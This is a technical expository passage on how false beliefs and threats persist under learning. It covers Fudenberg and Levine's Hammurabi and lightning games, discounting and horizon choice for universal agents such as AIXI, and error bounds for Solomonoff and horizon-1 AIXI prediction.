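To find out which ones, Fudenberg and Levine model a large population in each role of the game. Every agent plays $T$ times, each time against randomly drawn strangers, before a newcomer replaces it. Agents are Bayesians who maximise discounted payoff, and they see only how their own games end. Their priors may strongly favour one view of how the others behave but rule out no possible mixture of behaviour. In a steady state, the share of each population that uses each strategy stays constant.

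A state is patiently stable if it is a limit of steady states as lifetimes go to infinity first and the discount factor then goes to 1. The order matters because, at a fixed discount factor, an agent experiments for only a limited part of a very long life, so nearly everyone in the population has finished experimenting. Raising the discount factor afterwards makes agents experiment more before they stop, but experiments remain a negligible share of play.

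In 1993, Fudenberg and Levine proved that the limits at a fixed discount factor are self-confirming equilibria and that patiently stable states are Nash equilibria. The bandit example helps explain why patience has this effect. The last column of the table shows the share of agents who end up wrong about a good arm in a large population where everyone faces one, and that share goes to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

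### The lightning game

*Superstition and Rational Learning* takes its main example from the Code of Hammurabi, the Babylonian collection of laws. Under its second law, an accused man leapt into the river. If he sank, his accuser took his house. If he escaped unhurt, the accuser was put to death and the accused took the accuser's house. The law seems to rest on the superstition that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. Fudenberg and Levine ask why a society that can instil this belief would use accusers and a river when it could simply teach that lightning strikes criminals dead.

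In the lightning game, a suspect either commits a crime, which brings a benefit $B$, or exits, which brings nothing. Lightning strikes with probability $q$ in either case and costs the suspect $P$. The suspect believes that lightning always strikes a criminal. Crime then seems to yield $B - P$, compared with $-qP$ for exiting, so the belief deters crime if

$$B < (1-q)P$$

In fact, crime is better by exactly $B$. The no-crime outcome is self-confirming because nobody commits the crime that would disprove the belief that lightning punishes criminals. But it is not a Nash equilibrium, so it is not patiently stable. Young people try a few crimes, and most of them learn that crime does not affect their chance of being struck by lightning, so they keep committing crimes.

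The deterrence threshold shows how this depends on patience. (The calculation is again original, and it simplifies the suspect's beliefs to two possibilities: lightning strikes every criminal, or it ignores crime.) Suppose a suspect commits one crime. If no lightning follows, the threat is false and the suspect can continue forever. If lightning does strike, the suspect's belief in the threat rises, and a suspect who was only just willing to test it now stops. Compared with exiting, the test is worth $B(1-q\gamma)$ if the threat is false and costs $(1-\gamma)c$ if it is true, where $c = (1-q)P - B$. The threat deters a suspect who gives it at least the probability

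$$w^* = \frac{B(1-q\gamma)}{B(1-q\gamma) + (1-\gamma)c}$$

With $P = 10$, $B = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.27 at $\gamma = 0.5$, 0.58 at $\gamma = 0.9$, 0.93 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.992 at $\gamma = 0.999$. A strike probability of one half is unrealistically high for lightning, but it makes the numbers comparable with those for the river. Very patient people would test the threat unless childhood teaching had left them almost certain that it was real.

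### The Hammurabi game, with and without the river

In the Hammurabi game, the suspect moves first. If he exits, the game ends and both players get 0. If he commits a crime, an accuser who witnessed it either tells the truth or lies. After a true accusation, the suspect goes into the river and drowns with probability $p$. After a lie, an innocent third person goes in instead and drowns with the same probability. If the accused survives, the accuser suffers the punishment.

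The crime is worth $B_1$ to the suspect, a false accusation is worth $B_2$ to the accuser, and punishment costs either of them $P$. The payoffs, with the suspect's first, are:

| Accuser's choice | The accused drowns (probability $p$) | The accused survives (probability $1-p$) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | $B_1 - P,\ 0$ | $B_1,\ -P$ |
| Lie | $B_1,\ B_2$ | $B_1,\ B_2 - P$ |

The first condition, $B_1 < pP$, means that the real risk of drowning is enough to deter a suspect who expects the accuser to tell the truth. The second condition, $B_2 < pP$, makes the truth look better than a lie to an accuser who believes that the innocent never drown, because that accuser expects $B_2 - P$ from a lie and $-(1-p)P$ from the truth. In reality the guilty and the innocent are equally likely to drown, so lying is better by $B_2$.

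With $P = 10$, $p = 0.5$ and both benefits equal to 1, the accuser expects $-5$ from telling the truth and $-9$ from lying, although the actual value of lying is $-4$. The suspect expects $1 - 5 = -4$ from committing a crime and exits.

A simpler version of the game has no river. A true accusation always gets the suspect punished, and the accuser risks nothing. "Exit, truth" is still a Nash equilibrium, because an accuser who never gets to move loses nothing by planning to tell the truth. But an accuser who does move knows without experimenting that lying gives him $B_2$ and telling the truth gives him 0, so he lies. Suspects who test the law learn this, and the only patiently stable outcome is that people commit crimes and accusers lie.

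The river changes the result because it makes the accuser uncertain about the payoff from lying. In the game with the river, the no-crime outcome is patiently stable.

| Game | No-crime outcome is self-confirming | It is a Nash equilibrium | It is patiently stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning | yes | no | no |
| Hammurabi without a river | yes | yes | no |
| Hammurabi with a river | yes | yes | yes |

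Fudenberg and Levine prove this using subgame-confirmed equilibrium. This is a Nash equilibrium in which play is also self-confirming in each part of the game that begins one step off the path of play, meaning right after a single deviation. If the suspect commits a crime, the accuser's decision comes one step off the path. What the river does after a lie comes two steps off, and beliefs about it may be false. Their main theorem is that, in games where all players see every earlier move and no one moves twice, and under some further technical conditions, a subgame-confirmed equilibrium leads to the same path of play as some patiently stable state.

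The theorem shows only that the superstition can persist. The outcome with crime and lying is also patiently stable in the same game, and which outcome a society reaches depends on its initial beliefs. In the proof, Fudenberg and Levine choose priors in which people hold the superstition firmly enough that a fixed number of contrary observations does not change their behaviour.

### Why rare opportunities protect a false belief

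Accusers are as patient as suspects, and in the numerical example they would lose just as much by running the test. But accusers decide far less often. A suspect can use what he learns about lightning in every later round, while an accuser can use what he learns about the river only when he next witnesses a crime.

The threshold calculation extends to this case. If an accuser witnesses a crime in any given round with probability $f$, the random wait until the next one discounts its payoff by an average factor of

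$$\gamma_f = \frac{f\gamma}{1-\gamma+f\gamma}$$

This takes the place of $\gamma$ in the formula for $w^*$, with $1-p$ in place of $q$. For an accuser with $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same numbers as before:

| How often the accuser witnesses a crime | Effective discount factor between crimes | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 1 round in 10 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 1 round in 100 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
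| 1 round in 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

An accuser who is 70% sure that the river spares the innocent would try a lie if he witnessed a crime every round, but not if he witnessed one in every ten rounds. If he witnessed one in every thousand rounds, he would behave almost like a one-step agent, whose threshold is 0.20.

Fudenberg and Levine's own argument uses a more general bound. They assume that an experiment could bring the largest possible gain from the next opportunity onwards. Even then, a player will not experiment at a point in the game if he thinks the chance of reaching it is small relative to $(1-\gamma)^2$.

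The superstition therefore helps preserve itself. As long as accusers tell the truth, suspects who try a crime learn that it leaves them worse off and stop. Crimes become rare, so accusers have little reason to test the river, and they keep telling the truth.

This also depends on the order of the limits. If $f$ stayed fixed while $\gamma$ approached 1, $\gamma_f$ would approach 1 as well, and accusers would begin to lie. But lifetimes grow first, at a fixed discount factor, and the share of suspects still trying crimes goes to 0. Opportunities to accuse have therefore nearly disappeared by the time the discount factor rises.

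### When the punishment is death

In all three games, a punished player loses $P$ and then plays again, so a patient suspect can bear the loss the test might bring. If lightning killed him, the test would put every later payoff at risk.

Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that drowning and execution end a real person's part in the game. They suggest treating the players as families or criminal gangs, which keep what their members have learned. They also argue that death does not explain why the Code lasted, because the people who could discover that false accusers often escape punishment, and so undermine the Code, include those who escaped and are still alive.

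This answer works for the river, but not for the lightning. A person who expects to die for a first crime, and who doesn't care what the gang would learn from it, has no reason to commit one. So people might keep believing a false threat of death even if a single crime would disprove it, whereas they would not keep believing a false threat of a fine.

### Other ways to discover the truth

The river result also requires that accusers cannot create their own opportunities to accuse. Fudenberg and Levine exclude cases like a doctor who murders his wife and blames a stranger, because he could test the river as often as he liked. They have in mind a murder in the town square with a single witness who has no connection to the victim. A witness would also have difficulty lying repeatedly, since people grow suspicious of someone who keeps making accusations.

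Crimes and lies can also happen for reasons other than learning, such as mistakes or unusual temptations. If these crimes and lies bring players to every point of the game in a fixed share of rounds, the superstition cannot last. But for any given discount factor, it survives if the rate of such crimes is below some threshold. That threshold falls to 0 as the discount factor approaches 1, so less accidental crime is enough to end the superstition in more patient societies.

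Babylon certainly had some crime, whereas the model has none in the limit. Fudenberg and Levine reply that long but finite lives are the realistic case. Some people then commit crimes, some accusers lie, and a few learn that lying benefits them, but there are too few of them to upset the norm.

Later work shows that testing can even make a threat true. *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models* (Clark, Fudenberg and He, 2022) describes a game in which player 1 can stay out and get 0, or enter in one of two ways. Player 2 sees that player 1 has entered but not how, then chooses a friendly or a hostile reply. The first way gives player 1 a payoff of $-1$ whatever the reply. The second gives 2 after a friendly reply and $-5$ after a hostile one.

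The first way of entering never beats staying out, but it reveals just as much about player 2 as the second. It also has a higher expected payoff than the second if player 1 thinks a hostile reply has a probability above 3/7. But player 2's best response to the first way is a hostile reply, while its best response to the second is a friendly one. If most entrants use the first way to test player 2, player 2 does best to be hostile, and player 1 sees the hostile replies it feared. Clark and colleagues prove that staying out, with the hostile reply as the threat, is patiently stable.

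They also show how much depends on what players can observe without experimenting. In a game from the 2006 paper, three players move in turn, and each can drop or pass. If all pass, each gets 2. If someone drops, the game ends and that player gets 1 while the others get 0. Player 3 would pass, but player 2 wrongly expects player 3 to drop and so drops first. This leads player 1 to drop immediately. The outcome is patiently stable because player 2 rarely gets to move and doesn't find it worthwhile to test player 3.

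Clark and colleagues then let all three players choose their strategies at the same time and see one another's choices at the end of each round. The second player now learns that the third would pass without having to experiment, and the only patiently stable outcome is that everyone passes.

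## How far ahead should a universal agent look?

In the economists' models, the seller and the Babylonian accuser are given a discount factor, but whoever defines a universal agent has to choose one. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) described the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in AIXI. (Hutter expected the choice of Turing machine to matter only slightly, which the dogmatic prior later contradicted.) He was looking for a single choice of horizon that would work for every task. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) discusses the candidates in more detail.

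### Lifetimes, discounts and their drawbacks

If the agent will run for exactly $m$ steps, it can maximise the sum of its rewards up to step $m$. Hutter accepts this when $m$ is known, but $m$ is usually unknown because how long people keep an agent running depends on how well it does.

Hutter raised another drawback of a distant $m$ in 2000. The proofs he had then guaranteed accurate forecasts only over stretches much shorter than the agent's history so far, but an agent with a very long life ahead has to forecast much further. He hoped that its errors about distant rewards would behave like noise and have little influence on the present choice. *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) still lists convergence for an unbounded horizon as an open problem. Leike's later theorem about on-policy value also covers growing horizons.

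Geometric discounting needs no final step, and $\gamma$ can be naturally interpreted as the agent's probability of surviving each step. Hutter objects that $\gamma$ introduces a new arbitrary time scale of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. For any such scale, some task needs a longer one. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives the example that a horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

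Power discounting weights the reward at step $k$ by $k^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1$. The effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, so nobody has to fix a time scale in advance. Hutter finds this appealing because people aged $k$ years seldom plan more than about $k$ years ahead. In 2003 he thought it might meet every practical need, but he was uncomfortable with limiting the agent's foresight from the start.

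He preferred the universal discount, $\gamma_k = 2^{-K(k)}$, where $K(k)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $k$. Its effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. It also allows shorter horizons, since an environment can shrink its later rewards to reproduce a steeper discount.

Hutter raised no objection to this discount there, but it has two awkward features. No program can compute $K$ exactly, and the weights do not fall steadily. For example, step 1,048,576 is $2^{20}$, which has a very short program, so a reward or punishment at that step counts for more than one at most earlier steps.

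By 2006 Hutter was recommending quadratic discounting, a kind of power discounting with weights $1/(k(k+1))$, which sum to exactly $1/k$ from step $k$ on. The table compares some of these schemes by their effective horizon at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the number of steps that hold half the remaining weight.

| Scheme | Age 10 | Age 100 | Age 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of 2,000 steps | 996 | 951 | 501 |
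| Geometric, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| Quadratic, $1/(k(k+1))$ | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Near-harmonic, $1/(k \ln^2 k)$ | roughly 100 | roughly 10,000 | roughly 1,000,000 |

The near-harmonic weights are Hutter's computable stand-in for the universal discount.

### The immortal agent that never takes its holiday

Instead of discounting, one can let the agent's lifetime go to infinity. Hutter shows how to define such an agent whenever it has finitely many actions. At each step, it takes an action that is best for arbitrarily long lifetimes.

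His counterexample is a job in which $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work earn $l$ days of holiday. Each day of work gives reward 0 and each day of earned holiday gives reward 1. An agent that will live for 110 days does best to work for 10 days and then rest for 100, and one that will live for 10,100 days should work for 100 and then rest for 10,000. The longer the agent will live, the longer it should work before resting, so in the limit it works forever and its total reward is 0, the worst possible result. Alternating 2 days of work with 4 days off would have given it a reward on two days out of three.

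This agent knows its environment perfectly, so better learning would not help. Hutter expected AIXI to learn the rule through some trial and error, then make the same mistake.

Maximising the long-run average reward doesn't solve the problem either. No finite stretch of bad choices changes that average, so the agent has no reason to start behaving well today rather than next year. It would also be indifferent to a punishment that lasted a million steps and then ended.

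### HeavenHell

Some problems remain whatever the horizon. Hutter's HeavenHell example has two environments and two actions, 0 and 1, and only the first action matters. In environment $\mu_1$, starting with action 1 leads to heaven, where every reward is 1, and starting with action 0 leads to hell. In $\mu_0$, the outcomes are reversed.

An agent that knows its environment gets value 1. An agent that doesn't know its environment and always starts with the same action gets 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Tossing a fair coin gives an expected value of 0.5 in both. No policy can guarantee more, because making one action more likely raises the value in one environment and lowers it equally in the other. A Bayesian agent starts with the action it thinks more likely to lead to heaven. It learns which environment it is in from the first reward, after its first action has already determined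 the outcome.

The discount function makes no difference here, because a constant reward has the same value under all of them.

In response, Hutter suggested a more lenient standard, which counts wrong decisions instead of lost reward. An agent in hell has made one wrong decision, so its share of wrong decisions goes to 0 over time. He thought this fairer to an agent that had too little information to choose well. But the standard is harder on an agent deterred by a false threat. In the earlier example with the lever and the button, if the button is safe, the agent makes a wrong decision at every step, because it could still press the button and never does.

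In 2000 Hutter hoped that a large enough horizon, a general enough prior, or both would remove most if not all problems of balancing exploration against exploitation. The bandit results partly support this, since a patient gambler abandons a good arm less often. But the hope fails in HeavenHell, because the first action is irreversible however long the horizon is. A more general prior includes both environments but doesn't help the agent identify which one it is in.

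Hutter had doubts from the start, and the same paper leaves open whether the horizon hardly matters once it is large and simple to describe, such as $2^{2^{16}}$ steps, or whether it would become a central topic for universal agents. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009), he wrote that AIXI still lacked a convincing notion of optimality, and that the convergence results for agents were much weaker than those for pure prediction. Later work put firm limits on what any agent can achieve even in the long run.

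### Which agents keep to their plans

A discount scheme can also fail by making the agent change its mind. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, which they developed into a journal article in 2014, worked out exactly when this happens. They let the weights depend on the agent's age, so that $d^k_t$ is the weight an agent of age $k$ gives to the reward at step $t$. The scheme is time consistent if, in every environment, the plan that is best at one age is still best at every later age. They prove that this holds exactly when, for each $k$, there is a constant $\alpha_k$ with

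$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

One direction holds because multiplying all the weights by the same positive constant doesn't change which policy is best. For the other direction, suppose the agent must choose between a reward at step 50 and a larger one at step 60, with sizes that make it indifferent at age 1. If the ratio of the two weights has changed by age 40, the agent is no longer indifferent. Adjusting the rewards slightly then makes it choose one at age 1 and the other at age 40.

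Any scheme that gives each time step a fixed weight, however far away the step is, passes this test. Fixed lifetimes and geometric, power and universal discounting all do this. Geometric discounting is the only scheme that passes if the weights depend just on delay, as Robert Strotz showed for continuous time in 1955. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) states that almost every alternative to geometric discounting is inconsistent, which is right for weights of that kind. It adds that geometric discounting, the standard form, follows neither from rationality nor from how people behave. Economists chose it because it is easy to work with.

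Hyperbolic discounting, which some psychologists and economists use to describe people, can lead a person to reverse an earlier plan. It gives a reward $n$ steps away the weight $1/(1+\kappa n)$. With $\kappa = 1$ per day, \$110 in 31 days is worth \$3.44 today and \$100 in 30 days is worth \$3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, the \$110 is worth \$55 and the \$100 is worth \$100, so they take the smaller sum.

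A moving window can even make an agent postpone a reward forever. Suppose an agent counts the next $H$ steps equally, including the current one, and ignores everything after them. It can collect a single reward at a time of its choice, worth $t/(t+1)$ at step $t$. With $H = 2$, the agent at step 1 prefers to wait and collect 2/3 at step 2. At step 2 it prefers to wait for 3/4. The same happens at every later step, so it never collects the reward. An agent that discounts geometrically with $\gamma = 0.9$ plans to collect at step 3 and does so.

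With $H = 1$ the agent collects 1/2 immediately. It technically fails the test too, because its weights shift at every step. But at step 1 it is indifferent among all its possible later actions, so it has no plan that it could break.

The same procrastination affects deterrence, as an original calculation shows. Suppose an agent can take a one-off gain $g$ at any time and, if the threat is true, hell starts one step after it does so. With a window of one step, the agent takes the gain at once. With a window of two steps, its best plan is to comply now and take the gain at the next step, when the punishment will fall just outside the window. At the next step it makes the same plan again, so it never takes the gain if it gives the threat any probability above 0. An agent with a fixed lifetime also plans to take the gain at the last moment, but it carries out the plan at step $m$.

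An agent that knows it will change its mind can treat its later selves as other players in a game. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this game always has an equilibrium that no later self wants to abandon, but there may be several. In the waiting example there are two. The agent is ready to collect either at every odd step, and gets 1/2, or at every even step, and gets 2/3. They see the difficulty of choosing between equilibria as another reason to use a consistent scheme. Small inconsistencies do little harm, however, so an agent loses little if it cuts off a consistent scheme at a large enough depth, as practical planners do.

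### Discount functions in a simulation

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested several of these schemes in software. Their agent knew its environment, so that only the discounting would vary. At each step it could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000 by choosing the other action six times in a row, with no reward for the first five. Over a 200-step run, always taking the small reward earned 792, and always working for the large one earned 33,000. The agent planned by randomly sampling possible futures, usually 10 steps deep.

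| Discounting | Setting | Behaviour | Actions that broke the previous step's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | $\gamma \le 0.4$ | always the small reward | 0 |
| Geometric | $\gamma = 0.5$ | erratic | 0 |
| Geometric | $\gamma \ge 0.6$ | always the large reward | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | $\kappa = 1.8$ | always the small reward, while planning to start on the large one at the next step | 200 |
| Power | $\alpha = 1.01$ | small reward for about 100 steps, then a mixture, then always the large one | 0 |

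The hyperbolic agent at $\kappa = 1.8$ procrastinated. At every step it planned to take the small reward once more and then start work. The power-discounting agent earned 15,412 and never deviated from its plans, although its behaviour changed completely as it aged.

The settings at which behaviour changed are harder to trust. Lamont and colleagues report that the hyperbolic agent took the small reward at lower values of $\kappa$ and worked for the large one at higher values, but by their own formula, a higher $\kappa$ should make the agent more short-sighted.

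The power-discounting agent's hundred steps of short-sightedness are also puzzling. With weights $k^{-1.01}$, the large reward at step 6 counts for about 164 at the start of the run, while six small rewards together count for about 10, so an agent that planned exactly would go for the large reward from the first step. The short-sightedness therefore probably comes from the approximate planning, not the discount function. Lamont and colleagues had to use ten times as many samples and a shallower search for this agent because its behaviour was otherwise erratic. Their experiment shows that an agent can procrastinate indefinitely, but it is weak evidence about when a growing horizon changes an agent's behaviour.

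### Deterrence under a growing horizon

The effect on deterrence can be calculated exactly. What follows is again an original calculation, using Hutter's quadratic weights $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$.

Take an agent of age $t$ that can have a one-off gain $g$, with hell from the next step if the threat is true, and that otherwise gets $v$ at every step. For any discount function, the agent complies if the expected loss $w\,\Gamma_{t+1}v$ is at least as large as the gain $\gamma_t g$. Here $\Gamma_{t+1} = 1/(t+1)$, so the deterrence threshold is

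$$w^* = \frac{\gamma_t\, g}{\Gamma_{t+1}\, v} = \frac{g}{t\,v}$$

The threshold is inversely proportional to age. At age $t$ the agent responds to this threat like a geometric agent with $\gamma = t/(t+1)$, which is 0.5 at age 1, 0.9 at age 9 and 0.99 at age 99. Planning to deviate later doesn't help, because a deviation that isn't worthwhile now is even less worthwhile later. The table gives the thresholds for $v = 0.5$ and $g = 0.25$, as before, along with those for a lasting gain.

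| Age | One-off gain, then hell | Lasting gain, or hell | Lasting gain, or 10 steps of zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.056 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 99 | 0.005 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| 999 | 0.0005 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

An agent that assigns probability $2^{-10}$ to a hell will risk it for a one-off gain only before age 512. For a hell with probability $2^{-20}$, the threshold is age 524,288. However unlikely a hell is, it will deter the agent from some age on, provided nothing has lowered its probability by then.

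That condition matters because an agent will usually have tested the threat while young. If the opportunity exists from the first step, any agent that assigns the threat a probability below 0.5 takes the gain at once and finds out whether hell follows. A growing horizon makes the agent timid about actions that first become available late in its life, when it has a long future to lose.

As the agent ages, delaying the punishment also does less to weaken deterrence. If hell begins $d$ steps after the deviation, the threshold is multiplied by $(t+d)/(t+1)$, which is close to 1 when the agent's age $t$ is much larger than $d$. With these rewards, a hell that is certain to follow deters an agent of age 1 if it begins within 3 steps, an agent of age 10 if it begins within 210, and an agent of age 100 if it begins within 20,100.

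When the gain is lasting and the punishment ends, the threshold falls until age 5 and then rises towards 1, as it does under geometric discounting when patience increases. An agent that is 80% sure of such a threat obeys it at age 9 and tests it later. The scheme is time consistent, so the agent could have planned that test from its first step.

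## What is proved about prediction one step ahead

A horizon of 1 is the opposite extreme from a horizon that grows with age. An agent that looks only one step ahead would play chess badly and would never earn a holiday in Hutter's example, but it loses nothing when it predicts a sequence that its predictions cannot change. The strongest theorems about universal priors also concern this kind of prediction.

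### How fast a universal predictor learns

A predictor sees the first bits of a binary sequence and forecasts the next one. An unknown probability distribution $\mu$ generates the sequence. Ray Solomonoff's predictor uses a universal prior, so its mixture $\xi$ gives $\mu$ a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where the Kolmogorov complexity $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\mu$. A fair coin needs a short program, but a coin whose bias is an arbitrary 50-digit number needs a much longer one.

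Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the forecasts of $\xi$ converge to the true probabilities if $\mu$ is computable. In the form that Hutter gives, with $x_{<t}$ for the bits before step $t$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\big(\xi(0 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(0 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu) + c$$

where the constant $c$ depends on the choice of Turing machine but not on $\mu$. The sum runs over infinitely many steps and is finite, so the errors in the forecasts must shrink to 0. For example, if $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits, the sum is at most about 35 (leaving out the constant, as in the other examples below). A step at which the forecast is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum. The expected number of such steps is therefore below 3,500, however long the sequence is.

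The proof is short when the sequence is deterministic. Let $a_t$ be the probability that $\xi$ assigned to the bit that came at step $t$. For any $a$ between 0 and 1, $(1-a)^2 \le -\tfrac12 \ln a$. Summing over all steps shows that $\sum_t (1-a_t)^2$ is at most $-\tfrac12 \ln \prod_t a_t$. The product $\prod_t a_t$ is the probability that $\xi$ assigned to the whole sequence. That probability is at least $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is now the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence, so the sum of $(1-a_t)^2$ is at most $\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}K$.

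A similar argument limits the number of wrong guesses. If the predictor always guesses the bit it gives the higher probability, then it is wrong only when it gave the true bit a probability of at most one half. Each error at least halves the probability it gives to the sequence so far. That probability never falls below $2^{-K}$, so the predictor makes at most $K$ errors.

### Errors when the sequence is noisy

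No predictor can avoid all errors on a random sequence, so we compare the universal predictor with an informed predictor, which knows $\mu$. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter proved that the universal predictor makes finitely many errors whenever the informed one does. If the informed predictor makes infinitely many, the number of extra errors the universal predictor makes grows at most in proportion to the square root of the informed predictor's errors.

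He later extended this to losses, which let some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose every prediction brings a loss between 0 and 1, and let $L^\mu_n$ and $L^\xi_n$ be the expected total losses of the informed and the universal predictor over $n$ steps. Hutter's bound is

$$L^\xi_n - L^\mu_n \le 2\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + 2\sqrt{L^\mu_n \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)}$$

Suppose noise flips each bit of a simple pattern with probability 0.1, and the pattern and noise together have a $K(\mu)$ of 100 bits. The informed predictor is wrong 10% of the time. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the bound gives the following limits.

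| Bits predicted | Expected errors of the informed predictor | Most extra errors of the universal predictor | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 665 | 16.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 5,404 | 10.5% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 52,794 | 10.05% |

The extra errors grow only with the square root of the informed predictor's errors, so the difference between the two error rates goes to 0. Hutter concludes that the problem of sequence prediction is solved, except that no program can compute $\xi$ exactly.

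### Why the horizon does not matter for prediction

Hutter calls an environment passive if the agent's outputs do not influence it. A weather forecast, for instance, does not change the weather. The reward still depends on the output, because a correct forecast earns more than a wrong one.

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter treats prediction as a task for an agent. At each step, the agent outputs a guess at the next bit. Its reward is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, and it observes nothing else. Hutter proves that in this setting an agent that knows $\mu$ guesses the same bit whatever its horizon.

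Suppose the next bit is 1 with probability 0.7. Guessing 1 earns 0.7 on average at this step, and guessing 0 earns 0.3. The agent can work out the true bit from the reward whichever it guesses. For example, if it guessed 0 and got nothing, the bit was 1. It therefore starts the next step with the same knowledge after either guess, and its expected later rewards are the same. Only the expected reward at the current step differs, so the agent does best to guess the more likely bit at every step. The discount function makes no difference, because it only changes how much those equal later rewards count.

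The argument requires both that the guess does not change the sequence and that it does not affect what the agent learns. If the agent were guessing one of ten digits instead of one of two bits, being told only that a guess was wrong would still leave nine candidates, and some guesses could be more informative than others. Looking ahead might then help, unless the environment showed the correct digit after each guess.

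### AIXI with a horizon of 1

AIXI faces a harder version of the same task because it isn't told that it is predicting a sequence. Its universal prior includes environments where the reward depends on past outputs in any computable way. For example, some always reward a 0, and others reward repeating the last output. If the task is known, an unrewarded 1 and a rewarded 0 both show that the bit was 0. But AIXI's mixture treats them as different evidence, so AIXI has to learn what reward follows each output.

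In section 5.1 of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter considers AIXI with a horizon of 1, which at each step gives the output it thinks more likely to earn a reward. If the sequence $z$ is deterministic and computable, the number of wrong predictions over the whole infinite future is at most

$$2^{K(z)+c}$$

The later paper only sketches the proof, but Hutter's earlier report gives it in full. The proof tracks the probability that the mixture assigns to the rewards so far, given the outputs.

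1. One environment in the class generates $z$ and pays 1 whenever the output equals the next bit. Its program is only a constant number of bits longer than the shortest program for $z$. Any history that this true environment could produce therefore has a probability of at least $\alpha = 2^{-K(z)-c}$ under the mixture.
2. Suppose the agent gives a wrong output. The other output would have been rewarded, so the history so far, continued by that output and a reward, has a probability of at least $\alpha$. The agent chose the wrong output because a reward seemed at least as likely to follow it. The history continued by the wrong output and a reward must therefore also have had a probability of at least $\alpha$.
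3. No reward came. The probability of the actual history therefore falls by at least $\alpha$.
4. The probability starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so the agent makes at most $1/\alpha$ errors.

The bound is finite but far weaker than the one for the Solomonoff predictor. For a sequence with a complexity of 20 bits, the Solomonoff predictor makes at most about 20 errors, while this theorem guarantees only that AIXI makes at most about a million.

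The difference comes from how much weight an error eliminates. In pure prediction, the probabilities of the two bits sum to 1, so a wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. For AIXI, the probabilities of reward for the two outputs need not sum to 1. For example, it might assign a 2% chance of reward to outputting 0 and a 1% chance to outputting 1. If it outputs 0 and gets no reward, it eliminates only 2% of the weight.

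### The OnlyOne example

Hutter's OnlyOne example shows that no agent can have a much better guarantee that depends on complexity alone and holds in every environment. In this example, the agent has $N$ possible outputs, one of which always earns a reward of 1 while the rest always earn 0.

The agent can only try the outputs one after another. For any order it chooses, there is an environment in which the right output comes last, after $N-1$ errors. Describing this environment takes only about $\log_2 N$ bits, enough to name the right output, so $N$ is of order $2^{K(\mu)}$. With 1,024 outputs, the environment has about 10 bits of complexity, and the agent may make 1,023 errors. Each unrewarded output rules out only one candidate, whereas an agent that could ask whether the right output was in a certain half of the list would find it with 10 questions.

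Hutter points out that an error bound of this size is not useful for a realistic lifetime, which is much shorter than $2^{K(\mu)}$ steps. He suggests that the bound could still be useful if the early percepts contain most of the information about the environment, because only the remaining complexity should then count. Once all but 5 bits are known, a bound of order $2^K$ allows only about 32 further errors.

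OnlyOne does not settle how many errors AIXI makes in binary prediction, where there are only two outputs to try. Hutter suspected that the number is proportional to $K(z)$, as it is for the Solomonoff predictor. His arguments, which he admitted were weak, were that the two decision rules look alike and that he could not construct a sequence on which AIXI did worse.

An original calculation shows that AIXI can do much worse with an unlucky prior. The true sequence is all zeros. The agent puts nearly all its prior weight, in equal shares, on 1,024 misleading environments. The $i$-th environment gives no reward until step $i$, when it rewards an output of 1. The remaining 1/2,048 of the weight goes to an ordinary universal prior, which makes the whole prior universal by a lemma of Leike and Hutter.

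At each of the first 1,024 steps, one misleading environment gives a reward for outputting 1, and its weight is about twice that of the entire ordinary prior. The agent therefore outputs 1 and is wrong 1,024 times in a row. If the ordinary prior gives the true environment a weight of 1/8, the full prior gives it a weight of $2^{-14}$. A Solomonoff predictor that gave the true sequence this weight would make at most 14 errors. The example shows that the choice of machine matters a great deal for AIXI even at horizon 1. It doesn't refute Hutter's suspicion, which is about how errors grow with complexity on a fixed machine.

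### Deterministic sequences only

The theorem covers only deterministic, computable binary sequences, while Solomonoff's and Hutter's bounds for pure prediction also cover stochastic ones. Leike and Hutter state the result more broadly, citing section 6.2.2 of Hutter's 2005 book for the claim that AIXI with a constant horizon of 1 succeeds in sequence prediction. They add that no threat of hell can deter an agent this short-sighted.

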